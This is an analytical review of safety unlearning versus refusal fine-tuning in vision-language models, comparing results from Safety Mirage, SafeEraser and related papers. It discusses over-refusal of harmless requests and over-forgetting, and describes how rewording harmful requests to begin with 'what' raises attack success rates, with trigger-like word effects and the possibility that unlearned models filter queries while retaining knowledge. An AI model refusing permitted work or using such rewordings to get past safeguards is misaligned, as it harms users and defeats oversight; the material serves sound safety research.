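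Researchers tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The correct option stayed the same, so a model that could already answer the question should still have answered it correctly. Compared with the original Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell by 19.0% after RMU and by 27.8% or 50.9% after NPO, depending on the retain loss.

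A larger c made RMU models more sensitive to the inserted term. Stronger misdirection may therefore worsen performance on harmless questions, though Chen and colleagues' c = 10 is not directly comparable because they used a different model and different layers.

Chen and colleagues also use the backdoor comparison, but for supervised fine-tuning. They describe the word "what" as a trigger that leads the fine-tuned model to answer. If Dang and colleagues are right, unlearning can also create triggers.

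The comparison with "share" is imperfect. "SARS-CoV-2" is closely related to the knowledge the models were supposed to forget, so a cautious model might have some reason to react to it, whereas "share" is an everyday verb with many harmless uses in a VLM's earlier training. Better evidence comes from VLMs that fail on a harmless image–question pair because the question was in the forget set, which *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls over-forgetting. These models react to the text even though the picture makes the request harmless, but the trigger is the whole question rather than its first word.

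### A test of the objection

Researchers could test this objection directly by rewording VLGuard's harmless requests to begin with "share", giving both versions to Chen and colleagues' unlearned models, and counting irrelevant and nonsensical replies as well as refusals. If the rewording made such replies much more common in the unlearned models but not in the original LLaVA-1.5, the objection would be correct. If it did not make them more common, the unlearned models would not be using the word in the way the objection predicts.

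The refusal rate alone can't show whether unlearning avoids the shortcut, because a scrambled reply to a harmless request does not count as a refusal. Chen and colleagues found that models refused reworded harmless requests far less often after unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning, but they report the share of irrelevant replies only for harmful requests.

Researchers with access to the weights could also examine the activations. For RMU, they could measure whether the activations for harmless requests that open with "share" are closer to the random vector than those for the same requests opening with "what". They could then repeat the unlearning with both words balanced across the forget and retain sets to test whether the skew was the cause.

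### Knowledge, behaviour or the correlation itself

Much of the uncertainty about unlearning arises because it can have three different targets, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

*The WMDP Benchmark* aims to remove harmful knowledge from models. Its early method reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A model that lacks the knowledge should fail however a user words the question, so the opening word would not matter.

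Chen and colleagues also describe their method as removing harmful knowledge, but many requests in VLGuard do not depend on such knowledge. To misuse a private photograph, for example, a model may need only the ability to read text or describe a person, which it also needs for harmless questions. Removing that ability would make the model less useful in general.

Their training targets something closer to harmful behaviour. The forget set for RMU contains LLaVA's own harmful answers, and the loss disrupts the processing that leads to them. The model can keep the relevant knowledge and abilities as long as it does not use them to answer harmful requests. But this requires the model to recognise when a request is harmful. It could again learn a shortcut, because it can suppress harmful answers on the training data by recognising either the harm itself or the wording that goes with it.

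The remaining target is the correlation itself. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, use the term "association unlearning" for disabling a learned link between a label and an irrelevant attribute while keeping the ability to predict the label. In Waterbirds, for instance, the model should still recognise both kinds of bird and the water, but no longer use the water to identify the bird.

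A forget set of ordinary examples cannot easily express this aim, because the link is a property of the whole dataset. Lu and Ji therefore changed the forgetting loss in four existing methods. The new loss makes the background harder to predict from the model's internal features. It does this only among birds of the same kind, to avoid penalising the model for recognising the bird. For VLGuard, a similar loss would make the opening word harder to detect among the harmful requests and, separately, among the harmless ones.

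On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 11.8% after ordinary training and between 20.6% and 38.9% with the four adapted methods. A standard method for spurious correlations, which retrains only the model's final classification step, reached 81.3%.

Unlearning can also weaken a spurious correlation when researchers are trying to remove something else. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on biased data and then tried to make them forget an entire class. The models tended to forget the background that usually came with the class and to keep recognising the class itself. Accuracy rose on images of that class with an unusual background, when forgetting the class should have lowered it. The unlearned models' internal features also contained less information about the background.

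This result suggests that unlearning acts first on whatever feature the model relies on most. Unlearning might therefore accidentally weaken VLGuard's shortcut in a model that already has it. Chen and colleagues start from a model without the shortcut, so their experiment does not test this.

Removing a shortcut also does not teach a model what it should have learned instead. Dolgova and colleagues show this with a small mathematical model. Each input contains a shortcut that always predicts the label and a more complex feature that predicts it in the retain set but predicts the wrong label in the forget set. A model trained on the full dataset learns only the shortcut, because the complex feature's contributions cancel out. A model retrained without the forget set relies on the complex feature, however small the forget set is.

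One common unlearning method trains the model on the forget set with random labels, often together with ordinary training on the retain set. In Dolgova and colleagues' model, this never reaches the retrained solution. If the forget set is a fraction ε of the data, the strength of the shortcut relative to the complex feature settles at (1 − ε)/(2ε), which is 9.5 when ε is 5%. With retraining, that ratio goes to zero. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but under some conditions it takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch.

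They did not analyse NPO or RMU in this model, and a VLM has already learned something about harm from its language model's earlier training. But neither method's forgetting loss rewards the VLM for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones by their content. The training signal for that has to come from the contrast between the forget set and the retain set, whose requests also differ in their opening words.

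## Unlearning and supervised fine-tuning compared on the same data

Chen and colleagues applied RMU and NPO to LLaVA-1.5 using VLGuard, then gave the unlearned models the same rewording tests as the supervised ones. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, each in full and with LoRA. The baselines were mixed fine-tuning, post-hoc fine-tuning and training on filtered data without refusals.

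Unlearning performed far better than mixed fine-tuning when the wording of requests changed. With three rewordings beginning with "what", the 7-billion-parameter RMU model gave an unsafe answer to 10.18% of VLGuard's harmful requests and the NPO model to 12.92%, compared with 54.98% after mixed fine-tuning. When harmless requests began with "share", the RMU model refused 7.56%, the NPO model 11.69%, and the mixed fine-tuned model 91.76%.

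The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter models with all weights trained. Arrows run from the result with the original wording to the result with the reworded requests. The last row is the average accuracy on four visual question-answering (VQA) tests.

| Measure | No safety training | Mixed fine-tuning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, VLGuard | 64.25% → 90.27% | 0.23% → 54.98% | 2.49% → 12.92% | 1.29% → 10.18% |
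| ASR, SPA-VL | 46.42% → 52.08% | 14.34% → 37.73% | 18.49% → 24.15% | 17.73% → 22.64% |
| ASR, MM-SafetyBench | 48.81% → 91.27% | 0.60% → 48.81% | 4.76% → 20.24% | 2.98% → 17.26% |
| ASR, FigStep | 62% → 86% | 0% → 20% | 6% → 12% | 4% → 10% |
| Harmless requests refused, VLGuard | 0.36% → 0.36% | 4.48% → 91.76% | 2.51% → 11.69% | 1.25% → 7.56% |
| Harmless requests refused, SPA-VL | 14.72% → 9.81% | 68.68% → 98.87% | 16.60% → 17.36% | 18.11% → 19.24% |
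| Average VQA accuracy | 64.1% | 64.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |

The larger models and the LoRA versions followed the same pattern. On reworded VLGuard requests, the eight unlearned models had attack success rates of 9% to 18% and refused 5% to 12% of the harmless requests. The models trained on refusals all had attack success rates of at least 42% and refused at least 76% of the harmless requests.

When requests keep their original wording, supervised fine-tuning usually looks safer than unlearning. The mixed model answered 0.23% of VLGuard's harmful requests, while the RMU and NPO models answered 1.29% and 2.49%, and its lead was slightly larger on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. A developer relying on these standard tests would probably have chosen the mixed model, even though a single word could mislead it.

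Unlearning's advantage was smaller on SPA-VL's harmful requests than on VLGuard's. After rewording, the RMU model's attack success rate was 15 percentage points below the mixed model's on SPA-VL, compared with 45 points on VLGuard. The advantage was larger on SPA-VL's harmless requests, even without rewording. The mixed model refused 68.68% of them, while the unlearned models refused 16.60% and 18.11%, close to the 14.72% that LLaVA-1.5 refused before any safety training.

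The gap on VLGuard was already present with a single rewording, when the attack success rate was 5.06% for RMU and 6.99% for NPO, against 24.66% for mixed fine-tuning. If each try succeeded independently, three tries would raise the unlearned models' rates to 14.4% and 19.5%. The measured three-try rates of 10.18% and 12.92% are lower, so these models seem to fail repeatedly on the same requests. The mixed model's failures looked much closer to independent, which suggests that an attacker would gain less from further rewordings of the same kind against an unlearned model than against the mixed one.

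Noise, blur and altered colours in the images made little difference here too. On reworded harmful requests, the NPO model's attack success rate stayed between 12.47% and 13.15%, and the RMU model's between 9.73% and 10.41%.

On VLGuard's reworded harmful requests, RMU did better than NPO in every training setting, but usually by only a few points. The two were even closer on SPA-VL's reworded requests, where NPO did slightly better in the 13-billion-parameter LoRA models. With VLGuard's 442 requests, chance could produce a gap of 10.18% against 12.92% if the two results were independent. The FigStep rates are all even whole percentages, as they would be in a test of 50 requests, so the FigStep gap may be a single request. The gap between unlearning and supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard is far too large to be explained by chance.

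### The figures in the abstract

According to the abstract, unlearning reduces the attack success rate "by up to 60.27%" and unnecessary refusals "by over 84.20%". Both figures are percentage-point differences, and they come from different models.

The figure of 60.27 is the difference between two 13-billion-parameter models' attack success rates on reworded VLGuard requests, 69.23% with post-hoc fine-tuning and 8.96% with RMU. It is the largest gap between RMU and a refusal-trained baseline of the same size and training type. For the 7-billion-parameter models in the table above, the gap between mixed fine-tuning and RMU is 44.80 points. The abstract on ICLR's website gives 60.17%, which is probably a typo because Chen and colleagues' results yield 60.27.

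The figure of 84.20 is the difference in percentage points between the 7-billion-parameter models' refusal rates on reworded harmless VLGuard requests, which were 91.76% with mixed fine-tuning and 7.56% with RMU. With LoRA, the gap between post-hoc fine-tuning (95.14%) and RMU (4.84%) was larger, at 90.30 points.

As relative reductions, the two headline results would be larger, about 87% and 92%, but both use a supervised model under attack as the baseline. Compared with LLaVA-1.5 before safety training, RMU raised unnecessary refusals on the reworded VLGuard requests from 0.36% to 7.56%. The abstract's claim is about how much over-refusal a developer avoids by choosing unlearning over supervised fine-tuning.

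### Safe responses that are not refusals

A low attack success rate can mean that a model refuses harmful requests or gives irrelevant replies. Chen and colleagues separate these outcomes for VLGuard's harmful requests, before and after one rewording that begins with "what".

| 7-billion-parameter model | Judged unsafe | Irrelevant | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.25% → 74.43% | 30.09% → 21.95% | 5.66% → 3.62% |
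| Mixed fine-tuning | 0.23% → 24.66% | 0% → 5.20% | 99.77% → 70.14% |
| NPO | 2.49% → 6.99% | 46.42% → 48.72% | 51.09% → 44.29% |
| RMU | 1.29% → 5.06% | 93.96% → 89.29% | 4.75% → 5.65% |

RMU barely taught the model to refuse. After RMU, the model refused 4.75% of the harmful requests in their original wording, slightly fewer than LLaVA-1.5 did before safety training. Its attack success rate was low because the judge called 93.96% of its responses irrelevant, which is what RMU's loss should produce. The LoRA version behaved similarly, with 90.92% irrelevant responses and 5.21% refusals.

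About half of the NPO model's safe responses were refusals, and the rest were irrelevant replies. The refusals are surprising because NPO's forgetting loss does not use refusals as targets. Chen and colleagues do not explain them. The training may have made LLaVA's usual compliant replies less likely, and so made refusals that the underlying language model, Vicuna, had learned earlier more likely.

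An irrelevant reply denies the user harmful help, which is what the attack success rate is meant to measure, but it doesn't explain the failure or warn someone who doesn't realize their question is dangerous. Chen and colleagues present irrelevant replies as an advantage, because a model that refuses less often should also refuse fewer harmless requests. Yet in the captions to their sample responses, they describe a correct response to a harmful request as "a safe rejection". By that standard, the RMU model responded correctly to fewer than one in twenty harmful requests.

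Chen and colleagues' conference poster describes the change as a shift from "shortcut-based rejection" to "direct removal of unsafe content". The breakdown supports a narrower reading, that RMU stopped the model from giving relevant answers to these requests. An irrelevant answer could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer reach it from this particular input.

The judge may also make unlearned models look safer than they are. It rates relevance and quality rather than harm, so it can mark a badly written answer as irrelevant even if the answer contains something dangerous. RMU could easily produce such answers because it interferes with the model's processing. The judge's standard seems fairly demanding, since it rated 30.09% of LLaVA-1.5's responses irrelevant before any unlearning. A supervised model that stops refusing when a prompt is reworded tends to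 write fluent answers, which are more likely to be rated relevant and count against the model.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports a separate trial of safety unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which two scoring methods, a string-matching test and the safety classifier LlamaGuard-4, sometimes disagreed. In one case, the unlearned model replied to a harmful question that it didn't know, suggested looking on the internet, and then began writing another user's question. The string test counted this as a successful attack, while LlamaGuard-4 rated it safe. In a rarer case, LlamaGuard-4 rated as safe a reply that gave usable harmful instructions framed as fiction, but both the string test and human evaluators flagged it. Checking a sample of the RMU model's irrelevant replies by hand would show whether similar errors affect Chen and colleagues' figures.

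### Irrelevant answers to harmless requests

The same distinction matters more for harmless requests, where Chen and colleagues report only refusals. When the RMU model responded safely to harmful requests in their original wording, about one in twenty of those responses were refusals, and the rest were irrelevant. If harmless requests beginning with "share" fail in a similar way, the refusal rate of 7.56% could leave out most of the failures.

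A text-only experiment found this kind of failure. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then tested it on ten harmless questions that used the word "Challenger" in other senses. The model was supposed to answer roughly as it would have before unlearning, even if that answer was wrong. After RMU, it produced gibberish for all ten questions when the word was capitalised. Because gibberish is not a refusal, a count of refusals would have recorded no over-refusal.

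NPO rarely produced gibberish in that experiment, but in two cases it brought in unrelated information about the disaster. Two other methods, JensUn++ and PDU, answered every question fluently without refusing, so unlearning doesn't have to cause this failure. The test had only ten questions, and "Challenger" names the topic that the model had to forget, whereas "share" has no such tie to harmful content. The result is a good reason to check LLaVA-1.5 for irrelevant replies, but we can't use it to estimate how common they are in that model.

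Chen and colleagues' VQA scores are a partial check. They come from four tests: VQAv2 (general questions about photographs), TextVQA (questions that require reading text in pictures), ScienceQA (school science questions), and VizWiz (questions blind people asked about their own photographs).

The unlearned models lost little accuracy, which rules out a general collapse. Compared with LLaVA-1.5 before safety training, average accuracy across the four tests fell by 1.2 to 2.2 points with RMU, depending on model size and training type, and by 0.7 to 1.6 points with NPO. If RMU had turned some of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers into nonsense and left the rest alone, the drop from 64.1% to 62.9% would mean that it had ruined about 2% of them.

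These scores are weaker evidence about the requests that matter here. VQA questions are mostly short and factual, and probably few are commands that begin with "share". A model would probably confuse the forget set with the retain set on examples like VLGuard's harmless memes and personal photographs, which resemble its harmful ones. The unlearning runs also kept LLaVA-1.5's ordinary instruction data in the retain set, and those data include training questions from VQAv2. Good performance on VQAv2 therefore shows that the model kept an ability that training explicitly protected.

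In one of Chen and colleagues' sample responses, however, the mixed model refuses a harmless request beginning with "Share", while the RMU model does not. They present the RMU model's reply as a success. So the word does not disrupt every reply, but one selected example is not enough to estimate how often it does.

### What remains of the opening-word effect

The opening word of a request still affects the unlearned models in the same direction as the supervised ones. Their attack success rates rise when harmful requests begin with "what", and their refusal rates rise when harmless requests begin with "share". How much of this is a learned shortcut differs between the two.

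For harmful requests, the remaining effect may not be a shortcut. One rewording raised the attack success rate by 3.77 points for the RMU model and 4.50 for the NPO model, but by about 10 for LLaVA-1.5 without safety training. That model had never trained on VLGuard, so "what" questions seem to get more relevant answers even without that training. The RMU model's rate rose for the same reason, with relevant answers replacing irrelevant ones, even though its refusals also rose slightly.

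NPO looks a little more like supervised fine-tuning. Its refusals fell by 6.80 points, and unsafe answers replaced about two-thirds of the lost refusals. The drop is still much smaller than the mixed model's 29.63 points, partly because the NPO model had fewer refusals to lose.

Harmless requests give clearer evidence of a remaining shortcut. On VLGuard, the change to "share" moved the refusal rate of LLaVA-1.5 without safety training by less than 0.2 points in every setting, but it raised the refusal rates of all eight unlearned models by 3.6 to 9.2 points. Something in the unlearning runs made these models sensitive to a word that had barely affected them before.

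On SPA-VL, the rewording moved the 7-billion-parameter unlearned models about six points towards refusal relative to the model without safety training, much as it did on VLGuard. The unlearned models' refusals rose by only about one point, but those of the model without safety training fell by almost five.

The effect is still far smaller in unlearned models than in supervised ones. When all weights were trained, the word raised the refusal rate on VLGuard's harmless requests by 87 points in the 7-billion-parameter mixed model, by 9 in the NPO model and by 6 in the RMU model. By this measure, unlearning avoided about nine-tenths of the shortcut, unless the unlearned models gave irrelevant replies instead of refusing.

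The small remaining effect could come from the division into a forget set and a retain set, which may act as a weak label. The supervised part of the retain loss could also have contributed, and Chen and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

### Training with less forget data

Chen and colleagues also ran unlearning on random samples of the safety data, an approach called coreset unlearning. The table gives VLGuard results and average VQA accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter models.

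| Method and share of data | ASR | Harmless requests refused | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, all | 1.29% → 10.18% | 1.25% → 7.56% | 62.9% |
| RMU, 50% | 1.74% → 10.64% | 1.61% → 8.01% | 63.3% |
| RMU, 25% | 3.22% → 15.43% | 1.61% → 4.28% | 63.5% |
| RMU, 10% | 7.51% → 22.12% | 0.72% → 1.97% | 64.3% |
| NPO, all | 2.49% → 12.92% | 2.51% → 11.69% | 63.3% |
| NPO, 10% | 5.17% → 18.77% | 1.97% → 7.72% | 64.0% |

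Training on half the data worked about as well as training on all of it. With a tenth of the data, both methods kept most of their safety gains and lost essentially no accuracy compared with the original LLaVA-1.5. On reworded harmful requests, the RMU model's attack success rate doubled to 22.12%, still less than half the mixed model's 54.98%.

Chen and colleagues write that smaller samples lead to slightly higher refusal rates. In their figures, the RMU model's refusal rate for reworded harmless requests rose from 19.24% to 20.73% on SPA-VL but fell from 7.56% to 1.97% on VLGuard.

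The word "share" raised RMU refusals by about 6 points with all or half of the data, by under 3 with a quarter and by just over 1 with a tenth. This fall suggests that the remaining sensitivity to the word comes from the forget data. We would expect the same pattern if more unlearning strengthens the link between the word and the forget set. However, weaker unlearning may simply have changed the model less in every respect, and the figures for a tenth of the data are based on only a few refusals.

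The small-sample results also lack a matching baseline, because Chen and colleagues compare unlearning on 10% of the safety data with supervised fine-tuning on all of it. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 10% might also have produced a weaker shortcut and more harmful answers. Without that result, it is hard to say how much of the improved balance comes from unlearning and how much from using fewer examples.

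### Other differences between the methods

Unlearning and supervised fine-tuning used the same VLGuard requests, but refusals were not the only difference in their training. RMU's forget set also contained harmful answers, and both unlearning methods had a second retain term. Adding RMU's version of that term to supervised fine-tuning might by itself prevent many needless refusals.

The most important missing control is supervised fine-tuning on data with balanced opening words. If rewording a question didn't change whether such a model refused it, the problem would come mainly from VLGuard's skewed questions, and a developer could correct it while keeping clear refusals. If rewording still changed the model's refusals, the case for replacing refusals with unlearning would be much stronger.

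Training on the original requests with varied replies, or with explanations that omit the stock apology, would test a different part of the argument. Kim and Kim's text-only results suggest that removing the apology can reduce over-refusal without unlearning. A supervised model trained to give neutral, off-topic replies to harmful requests would be an even closer comparison with RMU, because both would avoid refusals and only the training method would differ.

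The choice of test words may also favour unlearning. Chen and colleagues picked "what" and "share" from their counts of VLGuard's opening words, so the words suit an attack on a model that learned to refuse from VLGuard. An unlearned model might depend on another word, or on some feature of the picture. A fair test of security would search for the worst cues for each model separately, as an attacker would. Chen and colleagues also report that the unlearned models resisted an optimised string of tokens, but they had optimised it on LLaVA-1.5 before safety training, not on the unlearned models.

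All the unlearning runs used VLGuard, so they don't show whether the method helps with a different pattern of cues. Unlearning with SPA-VL would test this, because training on that dataset gave "what" the opposite effect.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and relied on standard safety benchmarks. Both models are from the LLaVA-1.5 family, released in 2023. Newer VLMs often have much more safety training before developers fine-tune them, and some write out their reasoning before they answer. RMU's random activations could affect that reasoning in ways that tests on LLaVA-1.5 cannot show.

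Unlearning results can vary considerably with the model and training details. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in unlearned language models, found that RMU preserved performance on the retain set well while NPO damaged it badly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, NPO kept slightly more accuracy than RMU in all four settings. The ordinary fine-tuning term they added may have protected the NPO models. The ranking of the two methods in LLaVA-1.5 does not reliably predict their ranking in other models.

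No other group appears to have repeated the comparison, so independent replication would help most. Later papers have begun to treat the finding as established. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), which proposes a different safety method, cites Chen and colleagues as background for the statement that supervised fine-tuning "often reinforces spurious correlations" between textual patterns and safety responses, but does not retest it. The word "often" also goes beyond the original experiments, which covered one family of models and two safety datasets.

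## Other trials of safety unlearning in vision-language models

*SafeEraser*, by a different group, reports a result that seems to contradict *Safety Mirage*. It made LLaVA-1.5 unlearn harmful answers, then tested it on questions from the forget set paired with harmless pictures. The 7-billion-parameter model failed on none of these harmless pairs before unlearning, but on all of them after each of the four unlearning methods tested.

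### Over-forgetting in SafeEraser

The *SafeEraser* dataset has 3,000 images and 28,800 question–answer pairs. The images include 2,400 harmful ones in six categories, such as weapons and privacy. The pairs form three sets of 9,600: a forget set, a retain set and a set the researchers used for a remedy.

In the forget set, the harm comes mainly from the picture. A question might ask how to make the object shown, which is harmful if the object is a weapon but not if it is a chair. The researchers wrote the first questions by hand, had GPT-4o rephrase them, and collected LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful answers. The retain set has harmless questions about the same topics and about the forget set's pictures, such as what the weather is like in them.

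The four methods differ in what they add to the forgetting loss. Gradient ascent adds nothing. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, and KL minimisation adds a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on that set. Preference optimization, despite its name, does not work like NPO here. It uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to answer forget-set questions with refusals from a prepared list, alongside ordinary training on the retain set.

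The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first two numeric columns cover harmful requests held out from training. General ability is the average the paper reports over standard visual tests, which does not always match the individual test scores it reports.

| Method | ASR | Harmful requests refused | General ability | Harmless pairs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 10.4% | 64.4 | 0% |
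| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.3 | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 1.6% | 0.0% | 26.1 | 100% |
| KL minimisation | 1.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 | 100% |
| Preference optimization | 0.1% | 100% | 63.7 | 100% |

Chen, Deng and colleagues use the term "over-forgetting" for the failures on harmless pairs. They conclude that the models had forgotten the prompts in the forget set rather than the harmful knowledge.

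The training data help explain this outcome. Forget-set questions never appear with proper answers, but the forget set's pictures do, in the retain set. A model can therefore tell the two sets apart perfectly from the question alone, and it gains nothing from judging the question and picture together. This cue is more reliable than the one in VLGuard, where the opening word is an imperfect guide to which set a request belongs to.

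Some of the failures occurred simply because unlearning had broken the model. Gradient ascent also ruined its answers to retain-set questions, and gradient difference and KL minimisation badly damaged its general ability. A model in that state would fail many harmless requests whatever their wording.

Two results are harder to explain by a loss of general ability. After preference optimization, the model kept almost all of that ability but still failed every harmless pair. The 13-billion-parameter model also failed every pair after KL minimization, even though its score on GQA, a test of reasoning about everyday photographs, fell only from 62.6% to 61.2%. It did lose some abilities, as its score on science questions fell from 71.6% to 30.0%. But it refused none of the harmful requests, so over-forgetting doesn't require training on refusals.

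The paper defines its failure measure, the Safe Answer Refusal Rate (SARR), as a refusal rate, but the GPT-4o judge was instructed to count meaningless text as a failure too. The three methods without refusal targets made the model write meaningless text in response to harmful requests, so most of their failures on harmless pairs were probably also meaningless text.

### The Prompt Decouple loss

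The remedy in *SafeEraser* is to add the kind of example that the training data lacked. The researchers paired forget-set questions with harmless pictures, collected the original LLaVA's answers, and trained the model to reproduce those answers during unlearning. They call the added term the Prompt Decouple (PD) loss. The full objective is

L = −α · L(forget set) + β · L(retain set) + γ · L(decouple set)

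The minus sign makes the harmful answers less likely, and the other two terms preserve good ones. The same question now appears in training with both an answer to forget and an answer to keep, and only the picture distinguishes the two cases.

With this loss, SARR fell to between 28.0% and 30.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and between 27.3% and 32.3% for the larger one. The attack success rate on held-out harmful requests stayed below 4%. General ability partly recovered, from 26.1 to 50.7 with gradient difference and from 37.7 to 58.3 with KL minimisation.

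These gains depend on how the three terms are weighted. With α at 0.5 and the other weights at 0.75, gradient difference had a SARR of 28.0%. With α at 1.5 and the others at 0.25, the SARR went back to 100% and the model's answers on the retain set became useless.

The abstract reports a 79.5% decrease in SARR, but the main results show decreases of 66.3 to 72.7 percentage points, averaging about 70. The relative reductions are almost the same, because all the starting values are at or near 100%.

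The remaining failures vary widely by category. After preference optimization with the PD loss, the smaller model failed on 4.7% of the harmless pairs in the sexual category and 60.3% of those in the privacy category. This may be because a picture of a privacy violation can look much like an ordinary scene, such as one person standing near another who is using a phone. The model then has little visual evidence for deciding whether to answer.

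It is also unclear how well the remedy works beyond its training examples. When the researchers combined it with gradient ascent, SARR fell to 28.5%, but GPT-4o gave the model's retain-set answers an average score of 2 out of 100. The paper describes separate training and test portions for the forget set but not for the harmless pairs, so the test may include pairs the model trained on.

*Safety Mirage* lacks a control that uses supervised refusal training on balanced data. Preference optimization with the PD loss is close to that control. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 99.7% of held-out harmful requests, and its general score stayed at 64.4. Its SARR fell from 100% to 30.3%. The other methods had similar SARRs with the same added examples, but they damaged general ability more and produced almost no refusals.

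In this experiment, adding the missing examples mattered much more than choosing between refusals and unlearning. The result agrees with Xue and colleagues' finding that matched harmless examples prevent many needless refusals in text-only models. The cue in *SafeEraser* is a whole question, so the result does not establish the effect of balancing opening words in VLGuard.

### Why the two studies differ

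*SafeEraser* does not test RMU or NPO, the two methods that did well in *Safety Mirage*. Three of its four methods use plain gradient ascent on the forget set, which is much less stable than NPO. The fourth trains on refusals, so its 100% failure rate supports the warning in *Safety Mirage* about supervised fine-tuning.

The tests also differ in that *Safety Mirage* changes only the wording of the question, while *SafeEraser* changes only the picture. A model that had unlearned whole questions could do well on the first test and fail the second.

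In VLGuard, a model also does better by reading the question, because only the text separates safe from harmful requests about a harmless picture. In *SafeEraser*, a model that judges only the text will make mistakes when the picture changes, but training on the retain set without the PD examples never penalises those mistakes.

Finally, *SafeEraser* counts nonsense replies to harmless requests as failures, but *Safety Mirage* does not. This matters most for RMU, which made LLaVA-1.5 give mainly irrelevant replies to harmful requests. Testing the RMU and NPO models on *SafeEraser*'s harmless pairs, and counting refusals and nonsense separately, would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in test data and scoring.

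### Damage to the projector

Over-forgetting might also come from damage to the projector, which links the image encoder to the language model. In *SineProject*, Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025) measured how changes in the projector's weights affect its output during unlearning. They used the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest effects that weight changes of the same size can have. A high condition number tends to make training unstable. The condition number of the projector's second layer rose above one million during *SafeEraser*'s unlearning.

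Their method freezes the original weights W and trains an added term, so that the new weights are

W + sin(ΔW)

A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so no weight can move by more than 1 no matter how long training continues. The condition number then stayed below one thousand.

Combining this with preference optimization and the PD loss lowered SARR from 30.3% to 25.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 27.3% to 25.1% in the larger one. Both models still refused nearly all harmful requests. Human evaluators judged 87.3% of the baseline model's refusals inappropriate, which suggests most were real errors.

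Garg and colleagues describe unstable projector geometry as the main cause of indiscriminate refusal, but these results suggest it plays a smaller role. The added examples had already reduced SARR from 100% to about 30%, and stabilising the projector reduced it by only another two to five points. Their theorem is also too weak to support this explanation. It limits how large most of the effects of weight changes can be, but a condition number can still be high if the smallest effect is close to zero.

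Garg and colleagues describe Prompt Decouple as processing text-only and image–text examples with separate losses, whereas in *SafeEraser* it adds harmless pictures to forget-set questions. They took the baseline figures from *SafeEraser*, so the baseline and the new method may differ in more than the projector.

### Unlearning with text alone

*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, an earlier study by Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), suggested that safety unlearning might not need images. The researchers reasoned that every input to a VLM passes through its language model. They therefore trained only the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, using harmful and ordinary questions without images, and then tested the VLM on attacks that use images.

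Their loss has three parts. Gradient ascent makes harmful answers less likely, ordinary training makes a refusal such as "I cannot assist with this" more likely, and a penalty keeps responses to ordinary questions close to the original model's. Their supervised models are trained on the same refusal target, but without gradient ascent and with ordinary training on harmless examples instead of the penalty.

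The table shows attack success rates on two sets of image–text attacks, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard.

| Training | Harmful training data | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75.69% | 37.50% |
| Unlearning | text only | 7.52% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning | FigStep (images and text) | 28.47% | 21.03% |
| Supervised | FigStep (images and text) | 61.11% | 38.22% |
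| Supervised | JailBreakV (images and text) | 7.86% | 6.79% |

The two models trained on FigStep give the fairest comparison of methods, and unlearning did much better. But FigStep is a small set of one kind of attack. Supervised training on JailBreakV, which has attacks from eight sources, almost matched text-only unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces, so the variety of the harmful data mattered at least as much as the method. The JailBreakV model had an advantage on miniJailBreakV because the examples come from the same collection, though the researchers removed any overlap.

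Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that supervised training overfits because it pushes the model towards a reply very different from its usual one, so the model memorises which prompts should get that reply. They think gradient ascent first makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, which makes the refusal easier to learn. The main evidence for this hypothesis is the comparison on FigStep. Both approaches train on refusals, so the comparison provides little evidence about unlearning without them.

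Text-only unlearning took about 2.2 hours, while training with images took roughly 14. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions stayed about the same (68.54% compared with 68.17%). But on held-out text questions, an automatic estimate of how much people would like the answers fell from 0.49 to 0.31.

The study does not test for over-forgetting. In its published attack examples, the question refers to the dangerous items only as "the objects in the image". A model that learned to refuse such questions regardless of the picture would do very well on these attacks, but it would also refuse to discuss a picture of furniture. Testing the same questions with harmless pictures, as *SafeEraser* later did, would have revealed this behavior.

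### Words that trigger unlearned text models

Experiments on text-only models show more clearly what affects unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the forget set and measured how much hazardous knowledge the model could still use. With both RMU and NPO, a random 5% of the forget set worked about as well as the full set, as long as training ran longer.

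With only 1% of the forget set, RMU needed more than 70 passes over the data, compared with a single pass over the full set. Seventy passes over 1% of the data involve about 70% as many examples as one pass over all of it, so unlearning needed a similar amount of training but far fewer distinct texts. This suggests that unlearning depends mostly on a few features that the texts share.

Pal and colleagues identify those features as keywords. Training on keywords extracted from the forget set produced much of the unlearning effect, and they conclude that a small set of high-impact words drives it. In a biology dataset, such keywords may be a reasonable guide to the dangerous topic. VLGuard's harmful requests range from memes to private photographs and share fewer topical words, so phrasing could matter more there, though nobody has tested this.

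*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reaches a related conclusion from different evidence. It argues that these methods teach a model to filter out harmful queries without removing the information.

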